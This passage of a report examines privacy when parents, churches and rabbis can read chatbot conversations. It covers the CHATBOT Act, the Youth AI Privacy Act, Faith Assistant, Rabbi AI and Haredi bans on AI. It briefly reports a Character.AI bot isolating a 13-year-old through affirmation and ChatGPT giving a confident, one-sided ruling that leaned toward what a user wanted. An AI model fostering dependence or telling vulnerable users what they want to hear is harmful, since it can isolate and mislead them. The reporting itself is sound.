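They also do not show what parents read. Maheux and colleagues describe Aura as letting parents view their child's activity and sending them notifications, which suggests that the company collects far more than it passes on. Six of the nine authors work for Aura. The parents had accepted terms that allowed research on anonymised data, and a review board waived further consent, so nobody had to ask the children. To protect the children's privacy, the researchers removed names and made up the quotations they published. Some of the text may not have come from the intended child. Eight users were listed as one year old, which the researchers attributed to mistyped birth dates or to someone else using a family device.

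### What parents want to see

Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 American parents 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked what they would want to know. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In another, a child tells the chatbot "I love you." The researchers had an AI model write the exchanges and chose ones that a small group of parents had found realistic but disagreed about. The 24 parents had children aged 6 to 18 and were recruited around a university campus and through an online research service.

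Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert when a child asked about something worrying. Thirteen wanted the full transcript and eight wanted a summary, and parents could ask for more than one. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. Some planned to monitor less as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing a parent would read it. Others thought constant access might feel intrusive but judged it necessary for safety.

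On these figures, OpenAI and Meta have built what most parents want first, but for a narrower range of dangers. The parents wanted to hear about fires, hacking and cruelty to classmates as well as self-harm. Most were more troubled by what a question might reveal about the child than by the chatbot's answer, and a few worried that children felt comfortable asking an AI things they would hide from an adult. One parent suggested that children felt this way because they expected that the system "will not reveal" the exchange, and a child with doubts would value a chatbot for the same reason.

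The sample is too small to represent parents, and seeing worrying exchanges may have made participants want more oversight. Parents' requests in an interview are also a poor guide to what they will use. Golin says the overwhelming majority do not use the supervision tools they already have, partly because companies make them hard to find. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but does not give the number.

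Driscoll and colleagues did not interview any children, and they leave the effect of monitoring on teenagers' willingness to confide to later research. The closest evidence is CDT's 2022 survey of students' discomfort with school monitoring, but the software in question scanned nearly everything students wrote. Teenagers might accept a rare alert about suicide much more readily than a weekly list of topics, or a list they can see more readily than a monitoring keyboard they have forgotten about, but the survey did not include these comparisons.

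Driscoll and colleagues propose that children should have privacy by default, and that parents who want to see more should state a purpose and a time limit. This would restrain a parent who is merely curious, but it would do less for a child in a strict church, whose parents may believe that losing her faith would endanger her more than anything on OpenAI's list.

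## The CHATBOT Act and parents' access to full conversations

Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta withhold the text of teenagers' conversations from their parents. A bill in the US Senate, S. 4407, would require chatbot companies to show the full text to parents who choose a supervised account. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Curtis, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff, introduced it on 28 April 2026 as the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act, or CHATBOT Act.

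The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August after replacing the April text with a substitute and adding two amendments. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said the new version would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicide. Companies would also have to notify parents if a child with a family account seemed suicidal. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* adds that parents would "oversee and control" their children's use. Neither announcement mentions the full record of conversations that the April text would have given parents, so the substitute may have changed that part.

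After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The House had passed its own package of child safety bills in June, and *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) called the Senate bills' prospects in the House uncertain. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

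### Family accounts and parental consent

The April text of the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) treats children under 13 differently from teenagers of 13 to 17. A company that knows a user is under 13 may let the child use its chatbot only through a family account, whose settings a parent controls. The company does not have to check ages, but regulators can treat it as knowing a user's age if a reasonable person would have worked it out.

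When a teenager tries to open an account, the company must notify a parent, obtain the parent's consent and offer the parent a family account. If the parent consents but declines the family account, the teenager gets an ordinary account. The parent cannot read the conversations on that account, but it is fixed at the most protective settings for time limits, rewards, notifications, purchases, messages that the chatbot sends unprompted and reminders that the chatbot is not a person.

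That privacy might not last, because the parent can create a family account later. The April text does not limit the record to conversations held after the family account is created, so a father who creates one in March might be able to read what his daughter asked in January. A parent can also revoke consent without giving a reason, and the company must then suspend, delete or otherwise disable the teenager's account. The parent does not need the teenager's agreement to create a family account or revoke consent.

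The bill could also expose conversations teenagers had before it took effect. A year after enactment, companies would have to close the account of any known teenager whose parent had not consented. They would delete the teenager's data, but for 90 days either the teenager or the parent could request a copy, where technically feasible. A 16-year-old might have asked a chatbot about leaving her church when her parents had no right to see the conversation. Her father could refuse consent, which would close the account, and then request a copy of what she had written. Companies might dispute how much of a conversation they had to hand over, because the bill takes its definition of personal data from an older children's privacy law.

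The consent rule applies only when a teenager creates an account or profile. A teenager who used a chatbot without logging in would not need permission, and her parents would have no account through which to read the conversation.

### What parents could read

Section 5 of the bill entitles a parent with a family account to "a full record of the conversations and activity" of the child or teenager. The company must also provide features that help the parent "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the record contains.

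The bill does not define these features, but a search box or an AI-written summary would be an obvious way to provide them. Without them, a teenager would have some privacy because few parents would read all of a long record. With them, a mother could search for "Hell" and find every conversation that mentioned it, or ask an AI model whether her son still believed in God. Meta's list would show her only that he had asked about something under Spirituality.

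Parents could also choose to receive alerts when a teenager tried to bypass, disable or violate certain settings, such as the time limit. In the April text, the subject of a conversation does not trigger these alerts, so reading about atheism would not set one off by itself.

The April text makes no exception for a parent who is contributing to the child's problems. The abusive father in Common Sense Media's test scenario could have used a family account to read everything his daughter wrote. Companies would have to explain the settings to parents before they created an account, but would not have to tell a teenager when a parent opened the record. The bill also does not specify what happens to old conversations when the teenager turns 18.

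A separate control would let parents limit the number of messages, or the length of time, that the chatbot may draw on when it writes a reply. The company must delete material beyond that limit from any memory the chatbot uses to produce its answers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act*, the sponsors explain that long conversations make a chatbot more likely to drift into unsafe behaviour.

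This deletion does not apply to the record parents can read. Suppose a girl asks on Monday whether Hell is real, and her mother has limited the chatbot's memory to one day. By Wednesday the chatbot can no longer refer to the question, and the girl may assume it is gone, but her mother can still read it months later. The April text does not specify when the company may discard the record, or whether a conversation the girl deletes would also disappear from her mother's copy.

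### Which assistants the bill covers

The bill applies to a public website, online service or app that provides a chatbot "as its primary function". ChatGPT clearly qualifies. Meta's separate AI app probably does too, but Meta AI inside Instagram probably doesn't, because Instagram's main function is social networking. If so, parents might be entitled to their teenager's full conversations with Meta AI in the separate app but not in Instagram. Regulators could argue that Meta AI is itself an online service wherever it appears, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

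Snapchat and TikTok also have chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents app makers, praised the bill and its narrow scope in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026).

The bill also excludes chatbots limited to an educational product or to a narrow purpose such as customer service. Most chatbots built for schools would therefore be exempt, and schools could still decide what to show parents.

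A church's own assistant is harder to classify. A chat window on a parish website would be exempt, because the site exists mainly for other things. A separate app built around a chatbot would seem to be covered, but a church could argue that an assistant that answers only doctrinal questions is educational or has a narrow purpose. That argument would be weaker if the assistant also talked to teenagers about their friends and worries. An exempt assistant would not have to show parents anything. The bill does not restrict reports to people other than parents, so a church could send a teenager's questions to her pastor whether or not its assistant was exempt.

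### The argument for full access

Cruz said the bill would put parents in charge of how their children use chatbots. Lawsuits against Character.AI lend his argument some support. Nhando (2026) writes in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* that Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, did not know what her son was discussing with Character.AI because nothing existed to alert her. Garcia agreed to settle her case in January 2026. Another family's complaint alleges that a Character.AI chatbot called Hero isolated 13-year-old Juliana Peralta from her family through role-play and affirmation. She died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after opening her account.

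In a case like Juliana's, a full record has an advantage over alerts because a parent who can read the conversation does not have to rely on the company to notice the danger. Growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce a message alarming enough to trigger an alert, and ChatGPT's alerts proved unreliable in tests.

But a full record helps only if a parent reads it, and an alert may be a less intrusive remedy. Nhando reports that the Raine family's complaint alleges OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, and never alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If the family's allegation is true, the company had enough information to warn his parents without showing them everything he wrote.

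The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and several conservative groups. Another is the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, whose head defended accountability software after Google removed the apps.

### Objections from left and right

*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), makes the most detailed case against the bill. Mullin objects that every covered company would have to build the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. He notes that the government does not require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and he sees no reason to require it when she asks an AI the same question. He also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and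 people involved in lawsuits.

Some of EFF's criticism overstates the April text. EFF describes the family account as a default for teenagers, but parents would have to choose it, and they would not see the conversations otherwise. EFF also calls the record "permanent", although the text sets no retention period. The library comparison is stronger because it applies to the consent rule, which every teenager who wanted an account would face.

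EFF mainly worries that strangers will get hold of the record. Mullin mentions family disputes as another way for the wrong person to gain access, but EFF accepts in its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), that parents can and should set their own rules. A teenager who has stopped believing may most fear the parent the record is meant for, and better security would not help with that.

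*The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, focuses on what companies would do to avoid the bill's penalties, which it puts at more than $50,000 per violation. The bill explicitly does not require age checks, but a company that could be punished for misjudging a user's age might demand identification from everyone, and adults would then lose some of their anonymity. The foundation would rather encourage companies to offer family accounts than require them to.

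Some conservative activists also object. *The CHATBOT Act*, a Substack post by Conservative Ladies of America, called the full record part of a federal surveillance system, although the bill promises to empower parents.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, calls the bill flawed but supports letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Parents could do all of this without reading a conversation. ITIF's answer to Reason's concern about identification is to let parents mark a device as a child's during setup, so that apps would check for the mark instead of asking every user to prove their age.

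The bill would require federal auditors to study how many parents adopt family accounts and how well each control works. The auditors would have to consult parents, companies and child safety advocates, among others, but not teenagers. They might therefore miss that a teenager with doubts may stop asking questions, which is the harm that matters most to her.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act

On the same day, the committee approved the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which takes almost the opposite approach. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would have let the Federal Trade Commission decide how long a chatbot may use what a minor tells it.

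Markey's replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), sets the limits itself. A chatbot could use a minor's personal data in its replies only during the session in which it collected it. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. Parents could extend both periods, but no session could last more than 30 days. The bill would also ban advertising to minors, profiling them and training AI models on their data. It would not give parents access to conversations.

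The session limits restrict what the chatbot may use but do not expressly order the company to delete old chats. A stricter clause allows companies to process what a minor types only to produce replies, find risks of harm to users and deal with those risks. Read literally, this would make it hard for a company to prepare the searchable record for parents that the CHATBOT Act requires, unless regulators accepted the whole record as a way of dealing with a risk. Meta's weekly list of topics could raise the same problem, while alerts about suicide would easily count as dealing with a risk. The committee amended Markey's text further before approving it, so the final wording may avoid the conflict.

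During the debate, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer memory because it makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory put children at risk.

Privacy groups disagree about Markey's bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center endorsed it, though it regrets, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), that the committee removed families' right to sue. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, likes that the bill does not require age checks, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. EFF opposes the bill because companies would still need to know who is a minor. EFF wants the same limits for users of every age, which would also protect an adult who asks a chatbot about leaving her church.

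### Privacy from one's own parents

American law gives children little privacy from their parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, and lets the parent obtain that information. The CHATBOT Act would extend the consent rule to older teenagers and add tools for analysing their conversations. No general federal law currently entitles parents to a 15-year-old's chats or stops them from reading the chats on her phone.

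Courts have occasionally asked parents to justify secret monitoring. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother had recorded her teenage daughter's phone calls. A federal appeals court held that a parent may consent to such recording on a child's behalf if the parent reasonably and sincerely believes it is necessary for the child's best interests. The April text of the CHATBOT Act would not require parents to have a reason for reading their child's conversations.

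The Constitution protects minors' freedom of speech against the government, not against their parents. This makes the consent rule easier to challenge than a parent's decision to read the record. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, doubted that the state could keep speech from children simply because their parents had not approved it in advance. If it could, he wrote, it could also make it a crime to give a religious tract to someone under 18 without a parent's consent. A teenager who wants to ask a chatbot about another religion, or about having none, could rely on the same reasoning.

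The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child expects more restraint from parents. Its General Comment No. 25 (2021), on children's rights in the digital environment, says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's evolving capacities (her growing ability to make her own decisions). The committee warns that careless monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also encourages governments to prohibit practices that interfere with a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including some that infer what she is thinking or feeling. An AI tool that told parents whether their daughter still believed would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

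The general comment does not bind American courts. It interprets the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but never ratified, and even countries that have ratified it treat such comments as guidance. The convention itself recognises that parents may guide a child's religious choices in line with the child's evolving capacities. A parent who checked a ten-year-old's chats for signs of suicidal thoughts would probably meet this standard. Permanent access to everything a 17-year-old had asked would be much harder to defend, but the April text offers parents the same record at either age.

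## AI assistants run by churches and rabbis

A church that runs its own AI assistant can open the conversations in its own account, so it may not need a report. Parents who want to know what a teenager asks ChatGPT depend on OpenAI to tell them. People use church-run assistants mainly to ask about faith, so the logs contain much more about belief than a school's logs would.

Faith Assistant is a chatbot that churches, publishers and other ministries put on their websites. Gloo, a technology company in Boulder, Colorado, bought it in January 2025. Each ministry chooses the material that the assistant learns from, such as its sermons. According to Gloo's announcement of the purchase, the assistant answers questions, recommends resources and can connect a user with staff or volunteers. Gloo said then that it served more than 90,000 churches and planned a free version of the assistant that any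 church could set up.

### What a church can read

In March 2026 Faith Assistant was offering ministries a dashboard with "anonymized conversations" and data on the topics people raised most. Meta shows parents only topics, not conversations, though the parents know which child raised them. Faith Assistant does not explain what it removes to make a conversation anonymous. Even with names and email addresses deleted, a sentence such as "my husband leads the youth group" identifies the writer.

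The church decides who reads the dashboard. Under Gloo's terms of service, a customer may be able to set what each member of its staff can see, and is solely responsible for those settings. A church could limit access to the person who runs its website or give it to every pastor. The assistant can also connect to a church's calendar and contact database. Faith Assistant's *AI your way* presents this as a way to show people event times and answer common questions, and does not mention matching chats to members.

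The retention period for conversations is harder to establish. Gloo's *Privacy Statement*, last revised in October 2024, sets no fixed period and allows the company to keep personal information for as long as its business purposes require. When a church stops using a service, Gloo returns or removes the church's content, though copies may remain in backups. But where Gloo only processes data on behalf of a church, it refers people to the church's own privacy policy. A member who wants to know how long her question will be kept may therefore have to ask the church, which could reveal that she had asked one.

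Gloo's terms for its AI products, in force since August 2025, let it train its models on a customer's content, including prompts the customer submits, unless the customer opts out. It is unclear whether a question typed by a visitor to a church's website counts as one of those prompts. Either way, the terms let only the church, as the customer, opt out.

A user who wants a volunteer to call back has to give a name or a number, and Gloo does not explain whether the volunteer also receives the earlier conversation. The company may also collect internet addresses and device identifiers, so a conversation that looks anonymous to a pastor may be less anonymous to Gloo. If someone seems to need immediate help, Gloo reserves the right to give personal information to an organisation that can help, but does not promise to.

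### Rabbi AI

Aish, a Jewish educational organisation with users around the world, launched Rabbi AI in August 2025 because its rabbis could not keep up with the questions on its website. The three who staffed its live chat could hold about a hundred full conversations a day. In a limited test, the AI responded to more than 5,000 in a short time, according to Israel365 News' *New “Rabbi AI” to Meet the Growing Demand for Rabbinic Guidance* (2025).

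Noah Levin, Aish's chief product and marketing officer, said an internal system hides users' identities from the organisation. Aish keeps the conversations, but he said nobody can see them unless the user asks to speak to a rabbi, who can then read what came before. He did not say how long Aish keeps them. He also said there were too many conversations for a person to read. This is true but offers little protection, because an AI model could search them all in minutes, though Aish has not said that it does this.

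Israel365 News reports that the AI can flag a conversation for a rabbi when the user requests it or when the questions go beyond what the AI can handle. It is unclear whether a flag the user didn't request only prompts the AI to offer them a rabbi, which would agree with Levin's account, or lets a rabbi open the conversation without giving them the choice. The AI might well flag a long exchange about whether to stop keeping the Sabbath.

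Even then, most users would have little to fear from the rabbi. He may live on another continent, and he presumably has no say over their marriages or their children's schools. Someone like Yisroel, the Hasidic doubter in Fader's study, would be much safer with this rabbi reading his logs than with the therapist who was to report to the Committee on Modesty. A filtered chatbot for Haredi users would be riskier if local rabbis could read its logs.

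### A question that fits one person

Anonymity is weakest in a small group. In an invented example, a church of 150 people has an assistant on its website. A woman tells it that she recently divorced, has two children and works at the church school. She says she no longer believes that anyone hears her prayers, and asks whether she could keep her job if she stopped coming on Sundays. The conversation appears in the dashboard without her name, but these details could be enough to identify her.

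Suppose that 100 of the 150 are adults and that five of them have divorced in the past two years. Three of the five have two children, and one of those three works at the school. Each detail is fairly common, but only one woman fits all of them. The pastor, who probably helped her through the divorce, would recognise her without having to narrow down the numbers this way.

The same message sent to a Christian radio station with a large audience could have come from any of dozens of listeners. A promise to remove names therefore protects the station's audience far better than it does the members of a small church. The pastor could also guess wrong. If two women at the school had recently divorced, the pastor might suspect both, and the one who had never used the assistant could not prove it.

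Topic counts can identify people too. If four people use the assistant in a week and one asks about divorce, a pastor who knows of only one divorce can probably guess who asked. A church could reduce the risk by hiding a topic until, say, ten people had raised it, and by not letting clergy read the conversations.

There is no documented case of a church or rabbi disciplining a member over a chatbot log, though the design makes it possible. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because these assistants are new and a pastor who recognised someone would not have to tell her how he knew. But the dashboard differs from the Covenant Eyes reports at Gracepoint, which carried Grant Hao-Wei Lin's name and went to a leader who was already looking for a problem. A pastor with a dashboard would have to search for a conversation and then work out whose it was.

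### The pastoral case

Ministries want these assistants mainly because people have questions when nobody is available to answer. Emily Haring Thevarajoo of KCBI, a Christian radio station in Texas, said that Faith Assistant let the station offer answers and encouragement at any hour. In Gloo's announcement, she also said the analytics helped the station understand the "challenges our community is walking through" and had influenced how it approached donors, which a listener asking for prayer might not expect.

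An assistant can also help a doubter who wants to stay in her faith. She can ask whether a good God would send anyone to Hell, and get an answer from her own tradition, without seeing her pastor's disappointment. If the answer convinces her, nobody ever has to know she asked, and if not, she can ask to talk to a person when she is ready.

A pastor can help without knowing who is asking. If he sees that thirty people have asked about Hell this month, he can preach on it. Some of them might learn from the sermon for the first time that others share their doubts, which Kuran's work suggests is hard to discover in such groups. The pastor needs only the topic counts to do this. The pastoral case for letting him read whole conversations is weaker, though a church may want someone to check that the assistant gives sound answers and detects when people are in distress.

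Assistants like these are probably still a minority use of AI in churches. Barna Group and Gloo's *Majority of Pastors Use AI in Ministry Amid Concerns and Caution*, which presents 2026 survey findings, reports that only 13% of pastors do not use AI at all. But the most common uses include brainstorming, biblical research and graphic design, and 71% of pastors feel cautious about the technology.

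Churchgoers have been wary too. Grube's *Christian tech company purchases ministry-focused AI chatbot* cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of Christians thought AI would be good for the church and just over half disagreed. More recently, Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority* described Christians as more open than expected to using AI for spiritual growth, though still fearful of it. Gloo sells such tools and helped produce all three sets of findings.

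### What the law allows

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals a person's religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A message about losing one's faith clearly reveals such beliefs.

Another exception, Article 9(2)(d), covers nonprofit bodies with a religious, philosophical, political or trade union aim. It allows a church to process such data without explicit consent in the course of its legitimate activities, if it has appropriate safeguards. The data must concern only its members, former members or people in regular contact with it, and the church may not disclose the data outside the organisation without their consent. Because former members are covered, the church might keep a woman's old questions after she left. The church would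 need a different exception to process the data of a stranger who tried the assistant once.

The exception addresses a doubter's fears poorly. It stops the church from telling her employer what she asked, but it does not by itself stop the youth worker from telling the senior pastor. Other parts of the GDPR help her more. The church must explain why it collects the data, keep it no longer than that purpose requires and show her what it holds if she asks. If the church collected her questions to answer them, it would have trouble justifying using them later to discipline her.

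Removing the divorced teacher's name from her message would not necessarily free the church from these duties. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Her message would probably not count as anonymous if her own pastor could read it.

A church also cannot easily escape responsibility by leaving the data with someone else. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland could be jointly responsible with its preachers for notes they made about people they visited door to door, even if the community had no access to the notes. The case arose under the law that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines responsibility in much the same way.

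The United States has no general federal privacy law, and so no federal equivalent of Article 9. Many states treat religious belief as sensitive data, but most of their privacy laws exempt nonprofits, and California's main privacy law covers only businesses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company such as Gloo if it breaks a promise about privacy, but generally not against a church. Gloo's terms require churches to notify people or obtain their consent where the law requires it, but the law may not require American churches to do either.

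American courts are also reluctant to interfere in church discipline. In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), the elders of an Oklahoma church told the congregation about a member's sexual relationship after she wrote to resign. The state's Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected their discipline of her while she was a member, but not what they did after she withdrew. On that reasoning, the divorced teacher would be better protected once she resigned. But a resignation letter would tell the church she was leaving, which someone trying to leave quietly wants to keep private.

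### Cameras at Lakepointe Church

A church can also use AI to monitor what people do on its premises. In September 2026, critics accused Lakepointe Church, a megachurch in Rockwall, Texas, of monitoring people this way far more than safety required.

Lakepointe's pastor, Josh Howerton, confirmed on social media that the church had many cameras, though he gave no number, and said they were there to "keep our people safe". The cameras run on software from Coram, which describes the system in a case study with endorsements from two of the church's technology staff. The software detects weapons, reads number plates in the car parks and lets staff search the footage by typing a description. It works with cameras a church already owns, so a congregation might see no change when the footage becomes searchable.

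Nathan Apffel, who runs a YouTube account called The Religion Business, cited unnamed insiders as saying that Lakepointe's Rockwall campus alone had more than 400 AI tracking cameras. He said most staff offices had cameras and that leaders gave the reason as "accountability", which included preventing infidelity. *A Texas megachurch’s 400 AI-powered surveillance cameras are deeply disturbing* (Mehta, 2026) repeats these allegations. *How much privacy should you expect at church?* (Pidcock, 2026) quotes Mary Kuti, a former worship pastor at Lakepointe, as saying that cameras were hidden in the rafters of the music studio, where women had changed clothes without knowing the cameras were there. The office cameras and Kuti's account remain allegations.

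Howerton replied that critics could not complain both that predators go undetected in churches and that churches have extensive surveillance. He has a point about the children's areas, where many parents would welcome cameras. But his argument would not justify the cameras in offices, if the insiders are right that those are meant to deter affairs. Mehta argues that no church needs 400 cameras for safety, but he does not say how many would be reasonable for a church that, according to Coram, receives tens of thousands of people each weekend across its campuses.

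Cameras reveal less about belief than a chatbot log does, but people losing their faith often begin by coming to church less. Software that reads number plates could show how many Sundays a member's car had been missing. Nobody has accused Lakepointe of using it this way. The office cameras, if they exist, would matter most to employees, who could lose their income along with their church and might want to talk privately with a colleague before deciding what to do.

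## Haredi users who take their questions to AI

An AI assistant can also make it easier to leave a strict community if nobody in the community can read the conversation. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, found that ultra-Orthodox Israelis were asking chatbots about faith, money, sex and army service, often instead of asking a rabbi.

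### A filtered computer in Bnei Brak

Shomrim tested a chatbot at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The centre is a small, crowded room for residents who have no computer at home. Its machines connect through a very strict filter that used to allow only email and government websites, but by the time of the test also allowed ChatGPT, with restrictions.

The journalists wrote to ChatGPT as a yeshiva student. In one conversation, the student said he thought he was attracted to men and was afraid to tell anyone because his community would send him to conversion therapy. The filter should have stopped the conversation but didn't. ChatGPT told him that many people go through something similar, described the harm conversion therapy can do and explained how to contact support groups. It also encouraged him to rely less on his community and think more for himself.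 In a conversation about God, it described different theologies in detail, including some that deny there is a supreme being. When the student asked about joining the army, which his rabbis forbade, ChatGPT encouraged him to enlist and told him whom to contact.

The test shows that a Haredi user could get such answers, but not how many people seek them. The student's messages also leaned towards the answers he received. He had written that staying out of the army felt "wrong and immoral", and ChatGPT replied that Jewish law clearly required even a groom to leave his chamber and fight in a war that the Torah commands. Haredi rabbis know this rule and deny that it obliges yeshiva students to serve. A real student would have received a ruling as confident as his rabbis' ruling, with no explanation of why the two differed.

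Many Haredim seem to use chatbots. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative, non-Hasidic community, told Spiriton that almost everyone there has internet access, usually filtered, and that they all consult ChatGPT. A leading rabbi had told the community at a recent meeting that banning the internet was no longer possible. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Times of Israel, cites an informal 2025 survey of ultra-Orthodox Americans. Of the respondents, 94% said they used AI every week, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. An informal survey probably overrepresents people who are already online, so the true share may be much lower.

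### Malki

Malki, who is 21 and lives in Ramat Gan, left a very insular Hasidic community about a year before Spiriton's article appeared. While she was thinking of leaving, she tried to learn about the outside world, and it frightened her. She had grown up believing that it consisted of heresy, hedonism and drugs, with "no normal people". She had also learned to think of the Israeli organisations that help people leave Haredi society as monsters, and she did not dare contact them until a year after she left.

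For a long time she wrote down her thoughts only for herself. Then her parents decided to marry her off quickly, and around the same time she started using AI. She had been online before, but said that "it wasn't the same thing". Her first questions were about daily life. Later she asked about the effects of never touching a member of the opposite sex and the psychological effects of having a large family. She asked what tragedy is and what kinds of love exist. She also used AI to think about what work she could do and how to begin a life outside.

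The AI helped Malki plan what to tell her parents. She asked how to explain that she was leaving and how to deal with pressure from the people around her. She once asked whether, when and how she was allowed to be angry with her parents. A search engine would have been little use for that question, because the answer depended on what had happened between them. She said the conversations allowed her "not to be inside my own head the whole time".

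Megan Phelps-Roper had worked through her doubts with other people, and one she trusted told her parents. Malki's chatbot was not going to tell her parents, although anyone who picked up her device might have found the conversations. But it could not store her belongings, give her somewhere to sleep, or replace the friends who made life bearable for Fader's double lifers.

This is one woman's account, given after she left. Malki cannot imagine having managed without AI, but she was thinking about leaving before she used it, and people left Hasidic communities long before chatbots existed. Someone who talked to a chatbot and decided to stay, or who followed bad advice and regretted it, might have told Spiriton a different story. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI are a reminder that a private conversation with a chatbot can also do a lonely young person terrible harm.

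Spiriton mentions another way AI could make leaving the community easier. Haredi leaders try to keep subjects such as mathematics and languages out of their schools, partly so that members will stay. People can learn both from a chatbot, and knowing some of each improves their chances of finding work outside the community.

### From banning content to banning conversation

The Skver Hasidim, whose largest branch is based in New Square, a village northwest of New York City, were among the first to ban AI. On 27 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, their rabbinic court issued a notice with 17 signatures forbidding its use "in any way and form whatsoever, even via a telephone". Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, thinks the court saw AI as a kind of internet, because the notice called it "an open internet without any filter" and applied an existing prohibition to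 it. In the translation in Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* (2023), the rabbis warn of heresy "without limits". A filter could in principle remove the danger if it lay in what the chatbot might say.

Moishy Goldstein, a Brooklyn Hasid in the Chabad movement, tried this within days by releasing Kosher.Chat, a filtered version of OpenAI's chatbot for everyday questions, at a friend's suggestion. He told The Jerusalem Post that he understood the ban, because ordinary chatbots contradict the Torah "as a matter of fact" on subjects from geology to abortion. The newspaper asked Kosher.Chat whether ultra-Orthodox communities had any LGBTQ members. It replied that speculating about this was inappropriate and that Jewish law forbids same-sex relations. The student in Shomrim's test would not have learned from Kosher.Chat that he was not alone, as he had from ChatGPT.

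A filtered chatbot can be wrong about rabbis too. FrumGPT, also from 2023, answered text messages from people whose communities avoid the internet. The reporter for The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* asked it which rabbis were sceptical of Covid vaccines. It named three, including one who had died in 1995 and another who had encouraged people to get vaccinated. Several similar chatbots have appeared since, and Cooper finds it unclear whether any rabbi oversees them or what standard they follow.

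By 2026 some rabbis were objecting to people talking to AI at all. On 4 January the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey. According to Israel National News, the rabbis there had learned that people could reach AI through ordinary phone numbers, even from phones without internet access. In Israel a rabbinic committee blocks such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent. The attendees planned a communal fast and technical measures against AI on phones.

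Keene spoke to three attendees for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* and found that they had bigger worries than uncensored information. One rabbi feared that people who got used to a chatbot telling them what they wanted to hear would no longer cope with friction at home. The leaders also objected that AI removes the toil that makes Torah study holy. Byron (2026) reports in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that their decisions did not bind other communities and that some Haredi groups mocked them. Fader told Keene that the rabbis had wanted a total ban on the internet in 2012 as well, and had settled for filters once they realised a ban was impossible.

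In February 2026 the senior rabbis of the Ger Hasidim forbade any dialogue with AI, even for work or with a company's automated customer service, Israel National News reported. Followers may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under the supervision of a Ger centre. The rabbis called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and said many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking to it. Malki described much the same companionship as a relief. The ban on dialogue also addresses a risk that filters miss, since a chatbot that gives only approved answers may still become a person's closest confidant.

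### Blocked phones and filtered chatbots

Makers of phones for Orthodox users began blocking chatbots at about the same time. On 20 February 2026, *Let's Talk Tech*, a newsletter for Orthodox educators, reported that the Wonder Phone, some Purifone models and all FIG models now blocked them, although the block still had problems on the smallest FIG phone. The newsletter also urged yeshivas to block the main chatbot numbers on their phone lines.

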